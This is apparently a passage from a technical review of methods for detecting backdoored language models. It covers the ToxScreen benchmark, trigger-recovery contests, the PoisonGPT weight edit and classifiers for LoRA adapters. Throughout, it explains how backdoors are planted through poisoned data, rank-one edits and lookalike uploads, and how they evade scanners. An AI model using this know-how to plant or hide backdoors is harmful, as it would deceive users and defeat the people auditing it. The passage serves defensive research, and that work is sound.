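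Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss "fingerprints", which are secret trigger phrases that developers insert to recognise their own models. Microsoft has tried the scanner only on language models, not on models that also handle images or sound. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### An outside test of the first step

Hughes and colleagues did not run the scanner on their roughly 800 backdoored models, although those models would make a good independent test. The closest existing test is a small experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which checked only whether a backdoored model reproduces its poisoned training data. The researchers had their Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor.

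The researchers were promoting a rival method, and they chose a kind of trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim to handle. They also used a single decoding setting, while the scanner uses many, though they took slightly more samples than the scanner does. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the lower poison share from that of the vaguer trigger. When they ranked the 512 texts with their own detector, the Harry Potter question came second, so their method might help pick out a relevant text when a model recites very few of them.

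## The ToxScreen search of about 800 backdoored models

Microsoft's scanner takes its candidate triggers from text that the model has memorised. A defender can also start with a feared behaviour and search for inputs that cause it. However, many inputs can cause the same behaviour, and most of them are not planted triggers.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 contest, was an early measure of this problem. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants received the model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

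The organisers compared guesses with true triggers using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the wording of two texts overlaps. If Y is the set of true triggers for one output and X is the set of guesses, then

recall = average over y in Y of ( highest BLEU(x, y) over x in X )

The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, no better than random sentences in the style of the known triggers. Random guesses score above zero because short texts share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the contest, reports a recall of 0.14 for random guessing and about 0.17 for the best methods. PEZ, a standard search method used as a baseline, scored 0.105, worse than random sentences.

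Entrants had much more success finding strings that forced the model to produce the harmful outputs. Maloyan and colleagues call these strings unintended triggers. They also found that starting from the known trigger for one output could make finding a trigger for another much quicker. This rarely helps in practice, because defenders seldom have a known trigger.

### The models and their backdoors

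Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test trigger recovery more broadly. They fine-tuned six open chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to produce about 800 backdoored ones. There were five kinds of trigger:

- a single token, "pls", at the start, at the end or at a random position in the prompt
- a phrase, "the year is 2027", where the matching clean prompts said 2026
- a concept, which the training data expressed through names such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe"
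- a style, with the whole request rewritten in Gen-Z slang
- a named person, Elon Musk, with nothing added to the prompt

Each training set combined poisoned examples, normally answered requests of the same kinds without the trigger, and some ordinary instructions. The poison share was 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For every setting, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

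The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each payload and model size, followed by the false trigger rate, both in per cent.

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
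| Answers in a very negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Disparages the named person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Only some of the backdoors fit the paper's description of them as high-quality. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models hardly learned the negative tone, and the 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45% of harmful requests even without a trigger. Model size does not explain which backdoors worked.

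The defender in ToxScreen knows which payload to look for. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same research, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say this is necessary because every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For instance, a normal model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A detector that flagged any phrase with a strong effect on the answer would flag this one too.

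### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

The best-known way to search for such inputs is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to find jailbreaks. It adds a few arbitrary tokens to a prompt and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make a chosen answer more likely. It tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. In ToxScreen, the chosen answer began "Sure, here is", a typical opening when a model complies.

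Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. One variant also rewarded strings that moved the model's activations away from refusal. It found more effective jailbreaks but did no better at finding triggers.

These methods score a string only by its effect, so a jailbreak that makes the model comply scores as well as the trigger, and the search stops at whichever it reaches first. The search may also have missed triggers because it looked for strings that make "Sure, here is" more likely. The poisoned examples taught the model to give harmful answers from an existing dataset, and one answer printed in the paper begins "To inflate your popularity, you could use". A trigger that leads straight into such an answer may do little to make "Sure, here is" more likely. A fairer test would reward any compliant answer.

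### A look-up list that included the trigger

Hughes and colleagues got much better results with a cruder method. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, put each one into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. In the 28 combinations of model and backdoor they report, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger for harmful compliance worked on 97% of prompts, more than any other candidate.

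However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list, and they placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, which a defender wouldn't know. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tests it in the right place, but not that a defender could have found the trigger. The result is still useful, because a defender with a shortlist needs a way to check it.

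For a single-token trigger, the gap is small because a defender could test the whole vocabulary. Testing the list of 24,000 tokens took about 3.6 million answers per model, and testing a vocabulary of 150,000 would take 22.5 million, which is a lot of computation but possible. There would also be about six times as many tokens that could outrank the trigger, so one that ranked third on the short list might have a dozen tokens above it on the full one.

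Testing every possible trigger is impractical for longer triggers. Testing every pair of tokens would take about 3.4 trillion answers, and "the year is 2027" is longer than two tokens. A defender would need another source of candidates, such as text the model has memorised or the difference between its weights and those of a reference model, if one is available. Hughes and colleagues point out that Microsoft's scanner isn't designed for triggers that can appear anywhere in the prompt.

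According to the paper's abstract, the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". Besides the problem with the list, this claim is partly circular, because the method ranks strings by attack success rate and so is very unlikely to rank a weak trigger first.

A high rank can also mean little when most tokens have the same effect as the trigger. The planted trigger ranked first in one version of Qwen3-4B that should have labelled harmful prompts as unsafe, but 97% of random tokens also made the model label them safe. In another version, so many tokens worked better than the trigger at getting harmful answers that the trigger ranked 345th.

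### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked inside the model for a difference between jailbreaks and triggers, both of which can stop a refusal. Their idea is that a jailbreak overpowers the mechanism that produces refusals while it is still active, whereas a trigger bypasses it. The weights that normally produce a refusal would then have little influence when a trigger is present.

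To measure this, the researchers first score how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, using the refusal direction, a direction in the activations along which a model moves when it is about to refuse. They then measure how much this score depends on the weights, and how much that dependence changes when the input changes slightly. The change is large on a prompt that the model refuses, and much smaller if a trigger has bypassed the refusal mechanism.

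Let θ be the weights of the model's last few layers, x the input, h the activations and d the refusal direction. The inclination to refuse is

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Differentiating B once by the weights and once by the input gives a very large table:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

Each entry is the rate at which one weight's influence on refusal changes as one number in the input changes. The researchers summarise the table by its largest singular value, which is the biggest effect that any input change u of length 1 can have:

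σ₁ = max ‖M u‖

Finally, they compare the prompt with and without the candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c) / σ₁(x)

A ratio near 1 means the refusal mechanism is still engaged, and a low ratio suggests a trigger. Hughes and colleagues call this a measure of curvature because σ₁ depends on a second derivative, which describes how a slope changes.

A toy model with one weight w and one input x shows why the ratio ρ can separate two strings that have the same effect on behaviour. Suppose B = w·x, with w = 2 and x = 3, so B is 6. A jailbreak subtracts 5.4 from B and a trigger multiplies B by 0.1, so both leave 0.6. The mixed second derivative of w·x is 1. Subtracting 5.4 doesn't change it, but multiplying by 0.1 reduces it to 0.1, so ρ is 1 for the jailbreak and 0.1 for the trigger.

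In the real models, Hughes and colleagues shortlisted every candidate with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then removed those with a ratio above 0.80. They report that this discarded most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence for this is limited because they plot the triggers as one average per model size, so readers can't tell how many individual triggers would have been discarded. Elsewhere the paper sets the cut-off at 0.70, and some candidates would pass at 0.80 but not at 0.70.

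A filter that removes "most" of the non-trigger tokens may also leave a long list. In the Llama-3.1-8B model with the 97% trigger, the other tokens had a median attack success rate of 53%, so at least 12,000 of them would have been shortlisted. Removing 99% of those would still leave about 120.

The companion post is less optimistic, reporting that a vocabulary scan combining curvature with the refusal score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient methods. Curvature is therefore the more promising approach, but the scan still missed more than half of the triggers, and it can find a trigger only if someone has thought to test it.

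Hughes and colleagues also tried a simpler internal check, which failed. They measured the size of the refusal direction at each layer to see whether poisoning had changed it. In four of the six models, the size was almost the same in the backdoored versions as in the clean one, and in the other two the difference was too small to use.

### When the trigger is a concept, a style or a person

The single-token experiments are the easiest case for a look-up, but the concept backdoor behaved differently. Its training data contained various names for Joe Biden but never "Joe Biden" itself, which the researchers kept for testing. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the payload, at rates of up to 97%. Their curvature ratios, between 0.14 and 0.22, were as low as expected for a planted trigger. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians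 in general.

This leak makes the backdoor easier to detect, because many more inputs set it off, but harder to describe. A defender who found that "Barack Obama" worked as a trigger would still be wrong about what the attacker intended. The measured false trigger rate also depends heavily on the test prompts. If none of them mentions a politician, the rate can be close to zero even though the backdoor would often misfire in real use.

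Searches for concepts can also find ones unrelated to the real trigger. In one experiment in *discovering backdoor triggers*, a researcher found prompts that set off the payload, including complaints about a stressful job in finance, but they didn't involve the concept the team had planted. The team mostly disregarded this experiment because the model's training hadn't gone as planned.

A stylistic trigger such as Gen-Z slang is spread over the whole request, so a look-up has no single token or phrase to find. Individual slang words might set off the payload by themselves, as fragments of a fixed trigger do, but Hughes and colleagues leave open how well recovery works when a few tokens can't describe the trigger.

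ToxScreen describes the backdoor aimed at Elon Musk as the stealthiest in the benchmark. Even a question about Tesla's factories made the model criticize Musk, but it wrote normally about other subjects. Searching for odd tokens doesn't help find this backdoor, and a defender has no particular reason to ask about Musk.

But a defender who fears hostility towards some public figure doesn't need to search through tokens. Asking 20 questions about each of 10,000 well-known people would take 200,000 answers, far fewer than the token search needed. The backdoors aimed at Musk affected 55% to 100% of relevant answers, so he would probably stand out. This wouldn't work if the target were obscure, or if the payload appeared only in particular conversations about that person. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes a model whose payload is restricted in this second way. It encourages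 users only when they are inclined to take extreme action that would benefit a certain politician.

### Side effects that give a model away

Even when the trigger stayed hidden, many of the backdoored models had unusual scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their scores ranged from 7.5 percentage points below the clean control's to 10 above. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, and those that made answers more negative raised it, perhaps because a more negative model is more likely to reject a popular belief. TruthfulQA was the exception among the four standard tests, and average accuracy across all four stayed within about 2.5% of the controls'.

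Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could use such shifts as a warning. But they measured each shift against a matched clean control, and the defender in their scenario has no reference model. Without one, the defender couldn't tell that a TruthfulQA score was ten points higher than it should be. Such shifts may also occur only when a large share of the fine-tuning data is poisoned, since Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia model showed no comparable shift on standard tests.

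It is a clearer warning sign if almost any string can jailbreak a model, because a defender can see this without a reference model. But it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. The clean controls were trained to refuse harmful requests, so they were probably harder to jailbreak than an ordinary fine-tuned model. On a public hub, this sign would also flag models whose owners had just been careless about safety.

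An adaptive attacker can try to remove such traces by training the backdoored model to behave as much like the original as possible on clean inputs. Hughes and colleagues did this for some backdoors, which took about twice the computing power. Backdoors that made answers negative mostly survived in the smaller models, with an average attack success rate of about 68%. For backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, the rate fell from about 39% to 9%, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability. The experiment did not test whether the backdoors escaped a detector.

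The researchers also tried removing parts of the models, hoping that a backdoor would occupy a small region. Cutting half of the attention heads or half of another type of component reduced harmful compliance from about 21% to 7–10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a knowledge test. Removing parts didn't reduce the negative tone. When the researchers removed 90% of a model, its answers became more negative, even as its knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

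*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a related paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has a more pessimistic abstract than ToxScreen. It reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors", and that a search is likely to find jailbreaks instead. The companion post similarly says that the trigger is hard to recover, but that it is easy to tell something is wrong with the model. ToxScreen's more hopeful claim is based mainly on the look-up, which used a list that included the answer, so the related paper's abstract is the better guide to what a defender can do today.

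### Public contests

Contests are a useful check on these results because the people searching didn't plant the backdoors. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest that year in which the organisers poisoned five 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. Each model had a different secret string that made it comply with any harmful request, and entrants had to find the strings. As in the 2023 challenge, entrants knew what the triggers did.

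In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a harder problem by keeping the payloads secret too. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. This took 20,000 hours of computing on AI chips, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Entrants could download the weights, send prompts to the models and read their activations. They also had a 7-billion-parameter model to practise on.

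*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that about 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody solved the other two large models. The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made it spell out the golden ratio in words. The first large model worked out the next board when given a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules.

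Many entrants found behaviour that looked like a backdoor but wasn't. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) announced triggers for all the models after six weeks and thousands of tests. When the organisers published their answers, he added a correction saying that all of his triggers were wrong. His main evidence had been that the large models refused to repeat "I hate you" 100 times until he added a supposed trigger, such as a system prompt giving the date as October 2025. He now thinks the models were just playing along with the prompts.

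He had taken the idea of a date from *Sleeper Agents*, and tushard also found something similar. In tushard's tests, the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made the first large model write code that handled passwords less securely, but "Hello." had the same effect, so the change wasn't specific to the date. Trying such harmless alternatives takes little effort and rules out many false triggers.

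*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes the opposite confusion with the practice model. All sorts of questions about digits produced the golden ratio, and the investigator assumed for a long time that the real trigger must be something else. In fact, prompts similar to the trigger also activated the backdoor, as with the Biden trigger in ToxScreen.

The same writer made no progress on the large models by studying prompts and activations, but solved the first one on the last day by comparing its weights with those of the original model. The comparison highlighted tokens made of dots and the letter O, which turned out to be the cells of the board. Kruger had seen the same characters and discarded them as noise. This solution is a counterexample to Hughes and colleagues' claim that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload, although it depended on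 having the original model.

A smaller contest in July 2026 offered a bounty of up to $51,200 for finding one trigger sentence hidden in one of seven small models. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published scanner the organisers could run on the models missed the backdoor, and that some rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers designed the backdoor and ran these tests themselves.

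Entrants do better when they only have to weaken a backdoor. The Anti-BAD Challenge gave them backdoored models without the training data, a clean reference model or any information about the backdoor, according to its *Tasks and Application Scenarios*. The score is the geometric mean of how well a model still does its job and how far the entrant has suppressed the backdoor. The winning team scored 90.98 out of 100 overall on the challenge's leaderboard (2026). A model that scored 95 for its normal work and 87 for suppression would get about the same result, so even a winning entry may leave a backdoor that sometimes works.

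## Edited weights and downloaded adapters

*PoisonGPT* describes a 2023 demonstration in which Huynh and Hardouin of the firm Mithril Security planted a backdoor without poisoned training data. They used a published editing method to change one fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. The trigger was the topic itself. When someone asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin, but it still answered another question correctly.

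The firm uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of "EleutherAI". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only. Hugging Face disabled the page after the firm announced that the model was malicious, not because a scanner had detected the backdoor.

Huynh and Hardouin don't give a cost or an attack success rate, but the edit needed little more than a public model and one false statement. The edited model's accuracy was within 0.1% of the original's on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful statements. They conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. This is probably right, but ToxiGen is weak evidence for it because the false statement was about the moon, which ToxiGen doesn't cover. Questions about other astronauts would have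 been a better test of side effects.

### How an edit changes one answer

A language model computes its activations largely by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. If x is the list going into a matrix W, the result is Wx. The simplest edit adds a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers vᵀ:

W′ = W + u vᵀ, so W′x = Wx + u (v · x)

The number v · x measures how well the input matches v, and when it does match, the edit adds u to the result. If v matches the activations for the moon landing and is almost perpendicular to those for other subjects, the edit changes one association and leaves the rest nearly intact.

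For example, suppose there are only two activations, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 5). An input of (2, 0) matches v, so the edit adds (0, 10) to the result. An input of (0, 4) doesn't match, so its result stays the same. An input of (0.1, 4) matches slightly, so the edit adds (0, 0.5). Closely related subjects tend to have similar activations, so an edit to one subject can also affect the others, which gives a tester some chance of noticing it.

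*BadEdit* (2024) used model editing to plant backdoors. Khilar reports that its edits worked almost perfectly in the middle layers of GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, and were weakest when limited to the first ten or last five layers. A defender who inspects only the first and last layers could therefore miss the backdoor. Khilar also cites a later method, TrojFM, that changes only the numbers representing the trigger's tokens and achieves attack success rates of 93.5% to 98.3%.

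Such a small change can leave a conspicuous trace. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries

A rank-one edit adds the product of a column vector u and a row vector v to a weight matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the edit can change all 16.8 million weights, but u and v together contain only 8,192 numbers. Every row of the difference between the edited and original matrices is a multiple of v, so the difference has only one non-zero singular value. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions. Rounding the weights when saving them adds faint noise, but one singular value still stands out. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, especially if every other matrix in the model were identical to the original.

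### Checking a model against the original

The easiest check is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are file fingerprints that can also protect web-scale datasets. Anyone who compared the hash of the PoisonGPT file with that of EleutherAI's own file would have seen that they differed.

However, a hash is only useful if it comes from a trustworthy source. A user who downloads a model from a lookalike page and checks it against the hash on that page will find a match. A digital signature helps because it requires a key that only the publisher holds, so an intruder who replaces the file can't sign the new one in the publisher's name. But "EleuterAI" could have signed its model with its own key, and the user would still have needed to notice the missing letter. Neither check shows that the publisher's model was clean to begin with.

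A different hash doesn't prove tampering, because converting a model to another file format also changes the hash. A model can behave differently once quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight), so tests should use the version that will run.

If the hashes differ, a defender with both files can compute the weight difference, in which an isolated low-rank edit is easy to see. Legitimate fine-tuning makes the edit much harder to see, because ΔW then combines two changes:

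ΔW = ΔW_task + u vᵀ

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the suspect model's hashes will differ from the original's even without a malicious edit. If there is one, it is a single direction of change alongside the many that the new task needed, and it may not be among the largest. Comparing the suspect with clean fine-tuned models can help, and sometimes reveals the trigger. If the original model was never public, the defender can't subtract its weights from the suspect's and has to use methods that need only the suspect model, such as Microsoft's scanner.

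Huynh and Hardouin want publishers to provide stronger evidence of where a model came from. They argue that releasing the training data and code isn't enough, because randomness in the hardware makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and repeating the training would often cost too much. Their firm was developing a product to prove cryptographically that a model came from a particular dataset and program. Such proof would expose a later edit to the model, but it wouldn't show that the dataset was free of poison.

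### What adapter classifiers read

Someone who downloads an adapter already has the weight difference. A LoRA adapter stores each change as two thin matrices whose product is ΔW = BA. With a rank of 16, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 131,072 numbers. The defender can verify the base model by its hash and then concentrate on the adapter.

Low rank isn't a sign of tampering in a LoRA adapter, because every LoRA adapter is low-rank. A newly trained adapter also has no trusted original to compare it with. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers on collections of clean and backdoored adapters. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 adapters.

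Their classifier takes as input the changes an adapter makes to the query and value attention matrices in every layer. These matrices help determine which earlier tokens a model uses and what information it takes from them. The software first multiplies B by A so that the changes have the same shape whatever the adapter's rank. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices with about 1.07 billion entries. A small neural network condenses them and classifies the adapter as backdoored or clean, without running the language model.

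The classifier was 97% accurate on Llama-2-7B adapters when trained on 100 labelled adapters, half of them backdoored, and 100% accurate when trained on 200. The defender needs fairly few adapters but has to train them, which means guessing what an attacker would do. The defender also needs a new classifier for any base model whose matrices have different dimensions.

The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on whether the defender guesses the kind of backdoor correctly. Sun and colleagues used four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a certain grammatical structure and a biblical style. When they trained the classifier on one kind and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% (chance) and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. Training on three kinds at once, with some changes to the method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A defender should therefore train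 on as wide a range of backdoors as possible.

The classifier also failed on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that varies the rank during training. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, it had an AUROC of 0.000 on these, meaning it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. The weights clearly contained useful information, but the classifier used it in reverse. An adaptive attacker with a copy of the classifier can often get an adapter past it, though doing so usually weakens the backdoor.

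Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They take four attention matrices from one layer and compute five statistics for each. Two measure the size of the change and a third measures how many extreme entries it has. The other two measure how far the change is concentrated in a few directions. One of these is the largest singular value's share of the total:

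E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

E is 0.8 if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 if they are 4, 3 and 3. A simple rule linking a trigger to a payload should dominate the change and so raise E.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier then labeled 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones without a mistake. However, the new backdoors used the same two types of trigger as those in the training set, so the result doesn't show how well the classifiers handle unfamiliar triggers. With only 50 clean adapters tested per model, the false positive rate could also be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence.

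### Why detection got worse at 7 billion parameters

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tried to detect backdoored adapters with a single number. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 models into security filters that label prompts as harmless or as "injections" (attempts to hijack an AI system). The trigger, a citation of an internet standard, made the backdoored filters label injections harmless.

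In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 100%, with about 96% accuracy on ordinary prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model was easier to backdoor, since 15 poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 96%.

To detect the backdoor, Lelle measured the typical size of the change in each of the adapter's 196 matrices:

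size = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

Here ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of BA's squared entries. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, so it is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. The table gives the scores in millionths.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters tested | 4 | 4 |
| Backdoored adapters tested | 30 | 19 |
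| Range of clean scores | 102.4–105.2 | 57.8–63.2 |
| Range of backdoored scores | 106.2–111.9 | 57.3–64.2 |
| Average increase due to poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of clean scores | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

In the smaller model, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one. In the larger model, the backdoored adapter scored higher than the clean one in only 49 of the 76 possible pairs. Poisoning changed the score much less there, and the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and training data order, changed it more. Lelle tried 18 other statistics, and none had an AUROC above 0.70 at 7 billion parameters.

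The two sets of adapters aren't quite comparable. The larger model's set included adapters trained on only three poisoned examples. Those adapters had an average attack success rate of 6%, so they barely had a backdoor to detect. This probably explains part of the decline, but it can't explain all of it, because the adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had working backdoors and still scored the same on average as clean adapters.

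Four clean adapters are also too few to set a reliable threshold. Lelle flags any adapter that scores above the highest clean one. A fifth clean adapter from the same process as the other four would have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest and being flagged. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter, clean or backdoored, at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but needs clean adapters of the same rank for comparison.

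The score also failed on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, so size isn't the only reason it stops working. Its AUROC there was 0.556, although four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 for the larger Llama-2-13B, using a classifier that reads whole matrices and was trained on labelled backdoors of the same kind. The decline with size that Lelle found therefore applies to simple summaries of the weights, not to every detector. Still, Khilar notes that the TrojAI programme also found weight analysis much less effective on large, complex models, and none of these three adapter studies tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

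Researchers also disagree about which statistics are most useful. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the change was the least useful kind of statistic and that concentration was much better. At 1.5 billion parameters, Lelle found that size was the most useful and that several measures of concentration were close to guessing. The two studies used different base models, tasks and layers, and Lelle included matrices outside the attention mechanism, where most of the increase occurred. One statistic seems unlikely to work for every base model.

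### Running the adapter instead

Lelle had more success at 7 billion parameters by running the adapters. This test puts about 40 short phrases in front of known injections and measures how often the adapter labels the injections harmless. It flags an adapter if a few phrases have an unusually large effect or if the average effect is high. Using thresholds from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the test correctly classified all seven of the larger model's adapters that Lelle ran it on and all four Llama adapters, though only one adapter in each group was clean.

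The test relies on phrases that resemble the trigger, and which of them set off the payload depends on the base model. The smaller Qwen model responded to citations of other internet standards in the same series. Llama had learned to respond to the trigger's first word, "per". Lelle's meaningless control phrase, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", set off the payload on 85% to 90% of prompts in two of the three backdoored Llama adapters, apparently because its first token was also "per".

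A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that any of the phrases resemble it. When Lelle removed all the phrases related to the trigger, the test caught 83% to 87% of the smaller Qwen model's backdoored adapters and still raised no false alarms on the four clean ones. With a different trigger made of ordinary words, one of the test's two measures failed completely. It is also easier to recognise a bad answer from a security filter than from an adapter that changes a general assistant.

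A defender who has the original base model can also try to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. Sun and colleagues tested this on a backdoored adapter for classifying film reviews, which had an attack success rate of 100%. Blending its weights with those of the original model and then fine-tuning on clean reviews reduced the rate to 7.2%, while accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.1%. A model with no backdoor gave the attacker's chosen answer on 4.6% of the test reviews, so little of the backdoor's effect remained.

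## Reading a trigger from the weights alone

Classifiers for adapters label a file as clean or backdoored, but they don't reveal the trigger. Khilar tries to read the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, which avoids running an untrusted model that may misbehave on an input nobody has guessed.

The simplest method is to compare the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. If fine-tuning has moved one token's embedding much further than the others, that token may belong to a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the winners of the 2024 contest with five poisoned Llama-2 models ranked tokens this way. But LoRA training leaves the embeddings unchanged, so this method doesn't work on models trained that way. Khilar froze the embeddings in every test model, so any trace of the trigger had to be in the later layers.

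### Measuring how the change acts on each token

Khilar's defender has the suspect model, its base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that base. One of the clean versions serves as the reference model, so the weight difference ΔW between it and the suspect model excludes everything in the base model and some of what any fine-tuning would change.

If the suspect has been trained to respond to a certain token, the changes to the matrices that read this token early in the model should affect it unusually strongly. To measure this, the defender needs each token's representation at a given layer. Khilar gets this from the base model, which the defender already trusts, by placing every token after five neutral openings such as "In the year" and averaging the vectors that reach each layer. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor,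 and the defender can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base.

If x_l(k) is the resulting list of numbers for token k, its score at that layer is

σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖ over the matrices that read it

For example, suppose x has only two numbers and ΔW turns (a, b) into (0, 3a). A token represented by (1, 0) scores 3, and one represented by (0, 1) scores 0.

Using each token's embedding at every layer is simpler than using the layer's actual inputs, but less reliable, because a token's representation changes as it passes through the model. In a comparison on 12 backdoored models, embeddings led to the correct trigger word in 8, and the actual inputs led to it in all 12.

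### Why the raw ranking fails

These scores are nearly useless by themselves. Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean models with the same base, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. The scores therefore mostly reflect the base model, whose structure makes some tokens sensitive to almost any fine-tuning.

The solution is to ask whether a token's score is high for this model in particular. Khilar compares the clean models with one another in pairs, so five of them give ten comparisons. For each token, these provide an average score μ and a standard deviation s, and the suspect's score becomes

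z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k)

In an invented example, "the" scores 10 in the suspect model and averages 9.8 in the clean comparison models, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. "Ledger" scores only 3 in the suspect model but averages 1 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10. Ranking by z therefore puts "ledger" first, even though "the" has the higher raw score.

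Khilar tested both rankings on three triggers. The standardised ranking recovered all three, and the raw ranking recovered none. The clean models need not have been trained for the same task as the suspect model. In one test they had been trained on an unrelated task, and the method still recovered all six triggers. This makes the method more practical, because a defender may not have the suspect model's training data.

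The full procedure scores each token at the attention mechanism and the MLP that follows it in five of the early layers, for ten scores in total, and keeps the token's highest z. It then discards punctuation, digits and anything shorter than three letters, and returns the remaining token with the highest z.

### From "ledger" to the whole phrase

The trigger "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method is given neither the phrase nor its length. It returned "ledger", which it ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

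Khilar had made the test harder by adding decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", to the training data. These also came before questions, but the answers after them were honest. A method that only detected unusual prefixes could have returned "tally", which would have counted as a miss.

Khilar says an auditor who gets "ledger" back can try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes, which seems optimistic. Nothing about "ledger" suggests "Quartz", and trying every pair of tokens in front of it would take about 2.4 billion prompts. Because of the decoys, "ledger" may not set off the payload without the other word. Some runs return a better clue, such as "obalt", which two of three training runs gave for a model whose trigger was "Cobalt registry:".

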